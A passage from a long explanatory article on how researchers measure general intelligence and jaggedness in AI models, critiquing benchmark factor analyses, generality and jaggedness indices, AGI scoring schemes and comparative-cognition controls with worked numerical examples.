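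Kearns then built size into the factor model itself. In an ordinary factor model, the abilities are simply whatever best explains the scores. Here each ability depends partly on the model's size:

ability k = wₖ × log(size) + remainder

score on task i = Σₖ lᵢₖ × ability k + eᵢ

The weight wₖ is the effect of size on ability k, and lᵢₖ is the loading of task i on that ability. Before fitting this, Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy can't rise in a straight line for ever. If B is a model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the transformed score is based on

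log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

On a two-choice task, this makes an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent count about four-fifths as much as one from 60 to 70 per cent, although it is half as large in percentage points.

With the original scores and no size term, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. With revised scores and a size term, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and that including size revealed this.

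The thesis's results point to a different explanation. Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no size term, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The transformation had therefore split the dominant factor before Kearns added size. Adding size improved two indices that reward simpler models, but the version without it did better on the standard measures of fit.

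A higher-order general factor could still exist even when the split between factors is even. Kearns's analysis allows the factors to correlate, and all three of the large ones rise with the size of the AI model. Burnell and colleagues' three factors could also share a general factor.

The most direct evidence against the proxy theory is the average correlation of 0.48 that remained after Kearns removed the effect of size. Size also explained only about 47 per cent of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns then predicted the best models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. Size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 for principal components of the other scores and 1.16 for the model that combined size with other scores. If the other scores contained only information about size, they wouldn't have predicted so much better than size did.

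However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data and the length of training, both of which could affect many abilities at once. Some of the remaining 0.48 may reflect differences in data or training time.

### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer claims that the general factor in AI rose until early 2024 and has since declined as developers specialised. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but the main analysis uses five benchmarks, and only 19 models had scores on all five. These benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

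Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The first-component share fell to 77 per cent, with an average correlation of 0.71. The 77 per cent figure is more useful for models released at about the same time. It may understate how much the benchmarks share overall, because newer models partly owe their scores to better training, and removing the trend also removes that improvement.

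The evidence for a decline comes from dividing the models into four periods and analysing each separately, this time on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

These samples are far too small to show a trend. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period for parallel analysis, one shuffle in twenty gave a first-component share of 64 per cent or more. With four models, a share that high would occur by chance even more often. The figure for the latest period is therefore consistent with either no correlation or a slightly weaker general factor.

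The second eigenvalue for that period is also wrong. Krakauer reports 1.88 and suggests that a new dimension may be emerging. But the eigenvalues of four standardised tests must add up to 4, and the first component's 64 per cent share accounts for 2.56, leaving 1.44 for the rest. The correct value is about 1.41. The error apparently arose because the calculation mixed two conventions for estimating variance.

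Krakauer accepts that the last period proves little and puts more weight on the fall between the two middle periods, when the average correlation on four benchmarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.73. These samples contained only eight and seven models. By a standard test, a single correlation would differ by at least that much between such samples about 40 per cent of the time, even if the true correlation had not changed. Averaging several correlations reduces this uncertainty less than it would if they were independent, because they all come from the same few models.

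The share on five benchmarks was 77 per cent in the third period, the same as in the full sample with the time trend removed. Krakauer also sees this as confirmation, since models released within a few months of each other have little time trend to remove. But that is nearly as true of the second period, when the share was 92 per cent, so the match with the third period looks like coincidence.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows arithmetically from removing the component. If k tests all correlate equally, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average standardised score, so what remains must add up to zero for every model. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below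 it on others, and the remaining correlations all equal −1/(k − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, close to Krakauer's average.

The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs may share something beyond the general factor, but that doesn't mean improving one pair harms the other.

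### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The studies used different ways of deciding how many factors to keep, on very different samples:

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
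| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Different methods can disagree about the number of factors, even within a single study. In Ilić and Gignac's study, parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. Their final model added a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep a second factor, but parallel analysis rejects it because chance often produces a second eigenvalue that large with so few models.

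The threshold in parallel analysis falls as the sample grows. With 4,395 independent models and 19 unrelated tests, chance would rarely produce an eigenvalue above about 1.15, so the method can detect quite small factors. But if many of the models are near-copies, the true threshold is higher, and some of the five factors that Kearns kept may reflect families of models rather than kinds of ability.

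With a small battery, parallel analysis can fail in the opposite direction, by missing real factors. In Krakauer's main analysis, the first component accounted for 4.5 of the 5 units of variance, leaving 0.5 for all the others combined. The threshold for keeping a second factor was an eigenvalue of 1.48, so parallel analysis would have rejected a second factor even if it was real.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. Suppose mathematics tests correlate with one another at 0.8, as do vision tests, while any mathematics test correlates with any vision test at 0.5. Three batteries drawn from the same tests give different answers:

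| Battery | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Factors kept by Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mathematics, 2 vision | 2.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 mathematics, 1 vision | 4.55 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5 mathematics, 5 vision | 6.70 | 1.70 | 2 |

An evaluator who includes only one vision test will probably miss the separate vision factor, even though the models' abilities are the same whichever tests are used. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no visual tests, so it couldn't have revealed such a factor.

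Saturation, which occurs when many models approach a test's maximum score, can also create factors that don't correspond to separate abilities. Suppose nine models differ in only one ability, with levels from 1 to 9. On an easy test, scores rise up to level 5 and then stop, because the better models get everything right. On a hard test, every model up to level 5 gets the minimum score, and scores rise after that. One ability determines both scores, but their correlation is just 0.59. With several tests of each kind, a factor analysis would find an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor.

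A similar effect may explain Kearns's three large factors. Scores on each factor begin to rise at a larger model size than scores on the one before, and the third loads most strongly on tasks that only the largest models do well. Kearns interprets the factors as increasingly demanding kinds of reasoning, but they could also be the same ability measured at different levels of difficulty. Transforming the scores helps, but it can't recover differences between models that were all guessing.

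Saturation also lowers correlations among the best models. Once they all score above 95 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and errors in the questions. The benchmark then correlates weakly with other benchmarks, which an analyst might mistake for specialisation. Saturation is another possible reason for the lower share in Krakauer's third period, when average scores were much higher than in the second.

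### What the factor can be used for

A strong general factor makes it reasonable to predict that a model with high scores on several benchmarks will rank well on a similar one, provided the model resembles those in the sample. Its predicted score can still be inaccurate. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the tests had an average standard deviation of about 20 points, and the general factor left 34 per cent of the variance unexplained. A typical prediction error is therefore √0.34 × 20, or about 12 points. Roughly one prediction in twenty would miss by more than 23 points.

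The general factor is least useful for ranking the leading models, because their overall levels are close together. When Hardy and colleagues estimated the factor while accounting for model size, contributor and type of training, the new ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the new ranking's top 1 per cent. Scores on tests that resemble the intended work are more helpful than an overall rank for choosing between two leading models.

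Predictions are even less reliable when a new test differs from the old ones. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.09 between the picture version of Raven's matrices and the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the abilities may still be related, but the strong factor among standard benchmarks isn't enough to show that they are.

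The factor also doesn't show that improving one ability will improve the others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers have to work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. The common cause of high scores is then the developer's effort and budget, not something inside the model.

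Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues' results on training also support it. Models that used a chat template, usually a sign of training to follow instructions, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 1.05 units higher on the general factor.

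These comparisons are between models from different developers, who may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would start with identical copies of one model, train some of them on a single ability, and measure all the other abilities. Researchers can run this test on AI models, though not on people.

Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and see whether it correlates with the general component. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which benchmarks are unusual, because they rarely know what a model saw in training. Their search would also tend to turn up the benchmarks that fit the general factor least, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

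## Measuring how uneven one system is

A correlation requires scores from many models, but an evaluator can measure how uneven one model is from its own scores. The evaluator must first decide what an even model would look like. An even model could solve every task up to the same difficulty, score equally far above or below people on every task, or match people on each of their mental faculties. Researchers have built measures around each of these ideas, and a model can be perfectly even on one measure and extremely uneven on another.

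### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

The simplest measure of unevenness, the variation in a system's scores between tests, can be misleading. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two systems take the same six tests and both average 62.5 per cent. One scores about the same on every test, while the other fails two tests completely. The first looks more general, but it gets every question from one domain wrong, including the easy ones. The second system's scores vary because the tests differ in difficulty, and it gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

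Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the task's kind. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second integral, M, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks, and the spread compares the two:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

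spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose system P solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, M is 12.5, and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. System Q solves half of everything up to difficulty 10. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. System R fails everything up to difficulty 5 and solves everything from 5 to 10:

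| System | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

Normalised generality lets evaluators compare tests with different difficulty scales. It is 1 for a system like P, 0 when difficulty makes no difference to success, and −1 when the system succeeds only on the hardest items. The published formula takes the square root of a number that is negative for P, so anyone using it has to handle the sign separately.

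As long as success never rises with difficulty, we can treat the system as having a limit for each kind of task, a difficulty beyond which it always fails. The spread is the standard deviation of those limits. Q behaves as if its limit were 10 for half the kinds of task and 0 for the other half, so its average limit and its spread are both 5.

But Q would have the same curve if it could do every kind of task and got each one right on half its attempts. The spread can't distinguish a specialist from an unreliable generalist, although a user would want to treat them very differently. Evaluators can tell them apart by repeating each task.

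*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, shows one way to remove this noise. The researchers fit a smooth surface that predicts a model's strength in a game from five features of the game. They then measure how far the model's actual results depart from the surface, subtract the variance expected from sampling error, and call the remainder local jaggedness. DeepSeek-v3.1 scored 0.05, which is close to zero given that the measure varied by about 0.04 between draws of synthetic data. A model that got steadily worse as games became more complex could also score near zero, because the measure counts any predictable profile as smooth.

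### Generality without a general factor

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs, all of which had to continue series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions performed very well but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that fitted such progressions but failed easy ones that didn't.

The researchers also gave 23 mazes to 496 people. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, but some people were very general, solving nearly every maze up to their own limit of difficulty. A population can therefore contain very general individuals without having a strong general factor. About 13 per cent of the people had negative normalised generality, meaning that they did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones.

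Generality describes the pattern of a system's successes, whatever mechanism produces them, so a system made only of modules can be perfectly general. The invented species that added one module at a time are perfectly general if finding food, using a tool and deceiving a rival are in increasing order of difficulty, because each species then solves every task up to its own limit.

That pattern depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. She can use a property of the task, such as how many odours a rat has to remember, or count how many other subjects fail. Counting failures makes the measure depend on a population again, which it was meant to avoid. If she uses task properties, the result can still depend on which one she chooses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two measures of how hard each flower is to classify. The most general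 program was a type of decision tree under one measure and a support vector machine, a quite different method, under the other.

The problem is worse for language models, because no agreed scale covers both proving theorems and reading contour plots. One way to build such a scale is to rate tasks by what they demand.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, avoid the need for a difficulty scale by comparing the model with people on every task. For each one, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

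z = (x − μ) / σ

The next step is to clip z, so that values above 3 become 3 and values below −3 become −3. The list of clipped values is the jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, J. An index of zero means that a model is equally far above or below people on every task, not that it is as good as they are.

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the method with two of the company's models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

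| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Puzzle z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z values. It is 0.6 lower for the newer model because that model improved much more on puzzles than on mathematics.

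An index of 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing how uneven individual people are. Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of a group because no single person is equally good at everything. Suppose people's scores on the two tests were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about as strong as in ordinary human test batteries. About 7 per cent of people would then have an index of at least 0.91, and about 0.3 per cent would reach 1.50. On these assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro is unusually uneven but within the human range. If the correlation among people were weaker, both models would be less unusual.

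### How much the index depends on its ingredients

The example mixes two reference groups. Morris and colleagues describe the people in the mathematics comparison as experts, but not those in the puzzle comparison. If they had used ordinary adults for mathematics, both models might well have reached the clipping limit of 3. The models' indices would then have been 2.01 and 1.26.

The human standard deviation matters as much as the average. If people's puzzle scores were half as spread out, with the same average, the index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fall from 0.91 to 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro, even with no change in either model's answers. The effect is largest on tasks that almost everyone finds easy, which are the tasks that make people call AI jagged. People's scores on these tasks hardly vary, so a few mistakes can put a model several standard deviations below the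 human average.

The choice of tasks also changes the result. With five mathematics tests at the same z value and one puzzle test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would drop from 1.50 to 1.12. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a best score of about 50 per cent on reading analogue clocks. Adding clock reading to a battery will therefore give a different index from adding more mathematics.

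Clipping prevents one extreme score from dominating the index, but it gives a model 3 standard deviations above people the same score as one 10 above. Suppose a model's z values are 3 for mathematics and −1 for puzzles, and its successor's are 10 and 3. The gap between the unclipped values grows from 4 to 7, but the index falls from 2 to 0. As models pass the limit on more tasks, the index will tend towards zero even if they keep improving much faster on some tasks than on others.

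The tests' ceilings can also make a model look uneven. A model that answered everything correctly would have a z value of 2.50 for the mathematics competition and 1.57 for the puzzles, so its index would be 0.47. That unevenness comes entirely from the tests, but the index counts it the same way as a real weakness.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the clipping limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile, or using a method based on medians, which extreme scores affect less. They also say that a single number loses detail and that comparing models with unaided people is a simplification. They use the two benchmarks only to illustrate the method, and leave proper measurement of real models to future research. They add that jaggedness may be temporary, and that telling users about it could confuse them.

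They leave open what kind of tasks the profile should contain. Mental abilities give a manageable list of ten to twenty categories, but it is unclear how a weakness in one affects practical work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000. A third option is the tasks people use AI for, though these change as AI spreads.

A model may be more or less reliable in actual use than its benchmark average suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that benchmarks often count each area of work once, while users encounter each area in proportion to its size. Suppose a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time in nine small areas and 40 per cent of the time in a tenth, which accounts for 55 per cent of requests. Its average across areas is 85 per cent, but it succeeds on 62.5 per cent of requests.

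### A score for ten human abilities

Another approach starts from the abilities that psychologists have identified in people. It is often used to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no definition or test when he declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

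Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, offer a definition that others can test. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests, and give each a tenth of the total. The table shows marks out of ten:

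| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores for only these two models, so we can infer little from them about current systems. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps but thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of when a model would score at least 95 per cent.

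Whether GPT-5 is more even than GPT-4 depends on the statistic. The standard deviation of the ten marks rose from 2.7 to 3.1, which suggests that the profile became less even. But the average more than doubled, so the standard deviation divided by the average fell from 0.99 to 0.55, which suggests the opposite. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, uses this ratio across 22 areas. It first adjusts the scores for difficulty, based on how well ten leading models do, so a model counts as even if its strengths resemble those of other models, not those of people.

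The total also depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between abilities. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If these three counted as a single ability, leaving eight in all, GPT-5's score would drop to 47. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. They add that a system scoring 90 per cent overall could still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory.

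They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and eventually fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. On shorter tasks, though, a user may not notice the weakness.

### Averages that penalise weak points

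Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the marks lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati proposes a family of averages instead:

average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Each s is a score on one ability, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1. As p falls, low scores count for more, and when p is very negative the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from p = 1 to p = −1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58 per cent (one percentage point above the published total) to 24 per cent.

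The 24 per cent is fragile because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using the published scores, a replacement of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 15 per cent, and a replacement of 1 per cent gives 39 per cent. The choice between these replacements more than doubles the result, although no test could reliably tell the two levels of memory apart.

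Fourati considers the lower score more realistic because it is closer to what two versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark (about 10 and 18 per cent). But percentages on different tests aren't equivalent, so this is weak support. Fourati's stronger argument is that a system's weakest ability limits what it can do. That is true of tasks that need all ten abilities, but many tasks don't. For example, a model with no long-term memory can still prove a theorem in one session.

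### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, gives another list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, output generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and speed, which account for 13 of GPT-5's 57 points under the other definition, are not separate faculties on this list.

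They propose a three-stage procedure. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be private, independently checked, and varied in format and difficulty. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such sample, and their full score describes someone who has mastered every ability on the list, which few people have.

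The published profiles are hypothetical because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. Most people would not meet this standard. If scores were normally distributed and each pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 among people, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be about one in a thousand.

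They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. But a tool can change what a test measures. A system that can search the internet may do well on a memory test without remembering anything, so the people it is compared with should have the same tools.

### Whether human faculties bring human structure back in

Psychologists grouped skills into faculties such as working memory partly because those skills vary together among people. An evaluator who uses the same groups for AI may be assuming that the skills vary together in AI too, which is what she set out to test.

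Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a definition of general intelligence has to start with people because they are the only existing example. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues are more cautious. They describe their list of abilities as a starting point and say it concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for AI and that AI will probably develop abilities outside the list. Some systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser light (LiDAR) and producing images directly. Morris and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the list, warn that human categories could lead evaluators to overlook such abilities.

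These answers are adequate for a checklist. Scoring ten faculties separately doesn't assume that they correlate, and anyone testing whether AI can do what people can do has to start with human abilities. But evaluators reintroduce the human pattern when they average the skills within a faculty. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for working memory doesn't describe any of the results it combines, which are full marks for text, none for sound, a quarter of the marks for images and half for tasks that mix them.

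A test designed for humans may also measure a different ability in a model. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text. Enlarging a puzzle without changing its logic also lowered their scores. Poor vision may therefore explain some of the marks that GPT-5 lost for reasoning. It also lowers the model's scores for working memory, visual processing and speed, so these four apparent weaknesses could largely be one. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same problem in several formats before they decide which ability is missing.

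### Three meanings of even

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose an evaluator rates tasks by the computation they require, on a scale from 0 to 100. People can recognise faces up to difficulty 80 on average but can do mental arithmetic only up to 20, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. One system reaches 50 on both, and another matches the human averages:

| | Faces | Arithmetic | Spread | Jaggedness index | Human percentiles |
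|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit on both | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 and 99.9 |
| Same limits as people | 80 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 and 50 |

The system with equal limits is perfectly general and has the highest possible jaggedness index. The system that matches people has an index of zero but is much less general. The percentiles agree with the index because both compare each task with human performance.

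The disagreement would disappear if the evaluator rated difficulty by how many people fail. Recognising a face at level 80 and doing arithmetic at level 20 would then count as equally difficult, and the system that matches people would be perfectly general too. A scale based on human difficulty is useful for predicting where a model will surprise its users. It is less useful for learning how a model's abilities are organised, because an ability that people find effortless may be several abilities in a machine.

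## Inferring separate abilities from successes and failures

Most tasks require more than one ability, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. A model may also fail because of a problem with the test, for instance if it could solve the problem but misreads the format. Success can be misleading too, because a model may find a shortcut that works only on the test. Psychologists who study animals and infants have dealt with these problems for over a century, mostly by designing experiments that distinguish between possible explanations. AI evaluators can do the same, and can also compare results on thousands of varied tasks to work out which abilities would best explain them.

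### Controls for animals and infants

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a case in which researchers underestimated dogs. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there, and showed the dog that the container was now empty. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Researchers took this to mean that dogs lacked object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Later experiments showed that the dogs had been tracking the container instead of the reward, and other tests suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

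Researchers have also overestimated animals. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He could do this even when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

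The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested another explanation, that Hans was responding to cues from the questioner. If Hans could add, it shouldn't matter whether the questioner knew the answer. But Hans failed when the questioner didn't know it, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression and stopped tapping when he saw them. Pfungst gave these cues himself even when he tried not to.

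Comparative psychologists now routinely work this way. Before an experiment, they list the simpler strategies that could produce the same behaviour, then add a control condition in which each strategy would give a different result. They vary surface features that shouldn't matter, such as the colour or position of a cup. They also adapt the test to the species, so that an animal doesn't fail because of its senses, its body or a distracting container.

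Mitchell's second case study shows that even careful controls can miss something. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet play in which a wooden circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either shape, almost all chose the triangle. The researchers had checked simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward motion, and concluded that infants prefer those who help others.

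In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top but never bounced in the other scene. They repeated the experiment with the bounce at the top, at the bottom, or in both scenes. The infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and split evenly when the circle bounced in both. The first group replied in 2015 that the new version made it harder for infants to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, 37 laboratories published a repeat of the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. That result counts heavily against the original conclusion, though it doesn't explain why the infants in the first study chose as they did.

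### The same mistakes with AI

Language models can fail at arithmetic for a reason similar to the one in the dogs' container example. They process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. In a long sum, the tokens of one number may not line up with those of the other. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, a later version of the paper by Voudouris and colleagues, notes that grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve the answers, so the models had some ability to add that did not show in the usual format.

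Mitchell cites a similar result from a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank. Several small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, yet did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical. The models knew grammar but lacked something else they needed to make those judgments.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of inferring an ability from a high score alone. Some image classifiers recognise objects more accurately than people do, but changes too small for a person to see can make them fail. Voudouris and colleagues explain that these classifiers rely mostly on textures and other superficial patterns, so their high scores don't show that they recognise objects as people do.

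Mitchell and Martha Lewis varied the surface features of analogy questions to test a claim that GPT-3 matched people at analogies. In a typical question, "abc" changes to "abd", and the task is to change "pqrs" in the same way. They asked the same kind of question with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show how current ones would do.

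Another check is to ask for the reasoning as well as the answer. Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a coloured grid changes according to a simple rule. When people got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. In one puzzle, a model's rule relied on properties of the numbers that stood for colours in its text version, which people looking at coloured squares don't see.

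When the puzzles were images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the dimensions of the grid wrong. Accuracy thus overstated their grasp of the rules with text and understated it with images. However, a stated rule is only weak evidence of how a model found its answer. Mitchell points out that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, but a model could also invent a rule to fit an answer it had reached another way.

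### Measurement layouts

An experiment of this kind tests only a few explanations at a time, and the argument about the infants lasted 17 years. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) offer a faster method for systems that can take many tests. They describe each task by its demands, such as how far away a reward is. They then build a model, called a measurement layout, of how demands and abilities together determine success, and use it to calculate which abilities best explain one system's successes and failures.

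They developed the method on Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena with tests adapted from research on animals and children. An AI agent moves around the arena to reach rewards. For simple tasks, the core of the layout is

chance of success = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). As in the simulation of process overlap theory, the formula multiplies the two parts because success takes both abilities. The full version makes distance count for more when the reward starts behind the agent, and allows for random noise and a tendency to turn left or right.

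We then use Bayes' rule with the formula to infer abilities from results. Every combination of abilities starts out equally plausible, and each result raises the plausibility of the combinations that made it likely.

A simplified example shows how this can tell poor vision from poor memory. Suppose each ability is either good or poor. Finding a small reward takes vision, and finding a hidden one takes memory. An agent meets each of these demands 90 per cent of the time if the ability is good and 20 per cent of the time if it is poor. With good vision and poor memory, it finds a reward that is both small and hidden with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The table shows how likely each combination is after each result, in per cent:

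| Result | Both good | Only vision poor | Only memory poor | Both poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Misses a small, hidden reward | 7 | 29 | 29 | 34 |
| Finds a small, visible reward | 14 | 13 | 58 | 15 |
| Misses a large, hidden reward | 2 | 2 | 76 | 20 |
| Finds another small, visible reward | 3 | 1 | 91 | 5 |

The first failure has a probability of 0.19 if both abilities are good, 0.82 if only vision is poor, 0.82 if only memory is poor and 0.96 if both are poor. Dividing each probability by their total (2.79) gives the second row. After this failure, vision and memory are equally likely to be poor, but the next three results make memory the more likely weakness.

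The agent has now succeeded on half its tasks. Its inferred abilities imply an 86 per cent chance of finding a small, visible reward and a 22 per cent chance of finding a large, hidden one. An evaluator who knew only the average would expect it to succeed half the time on any new task.

The method needs tasks that vary the demands on vision and memory separately. If every reward had been both small and hidden, "only vision is poor" and "only memory is poor" would have stayed equally likely no matter how many times the agent tried.

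### Testing the layouts

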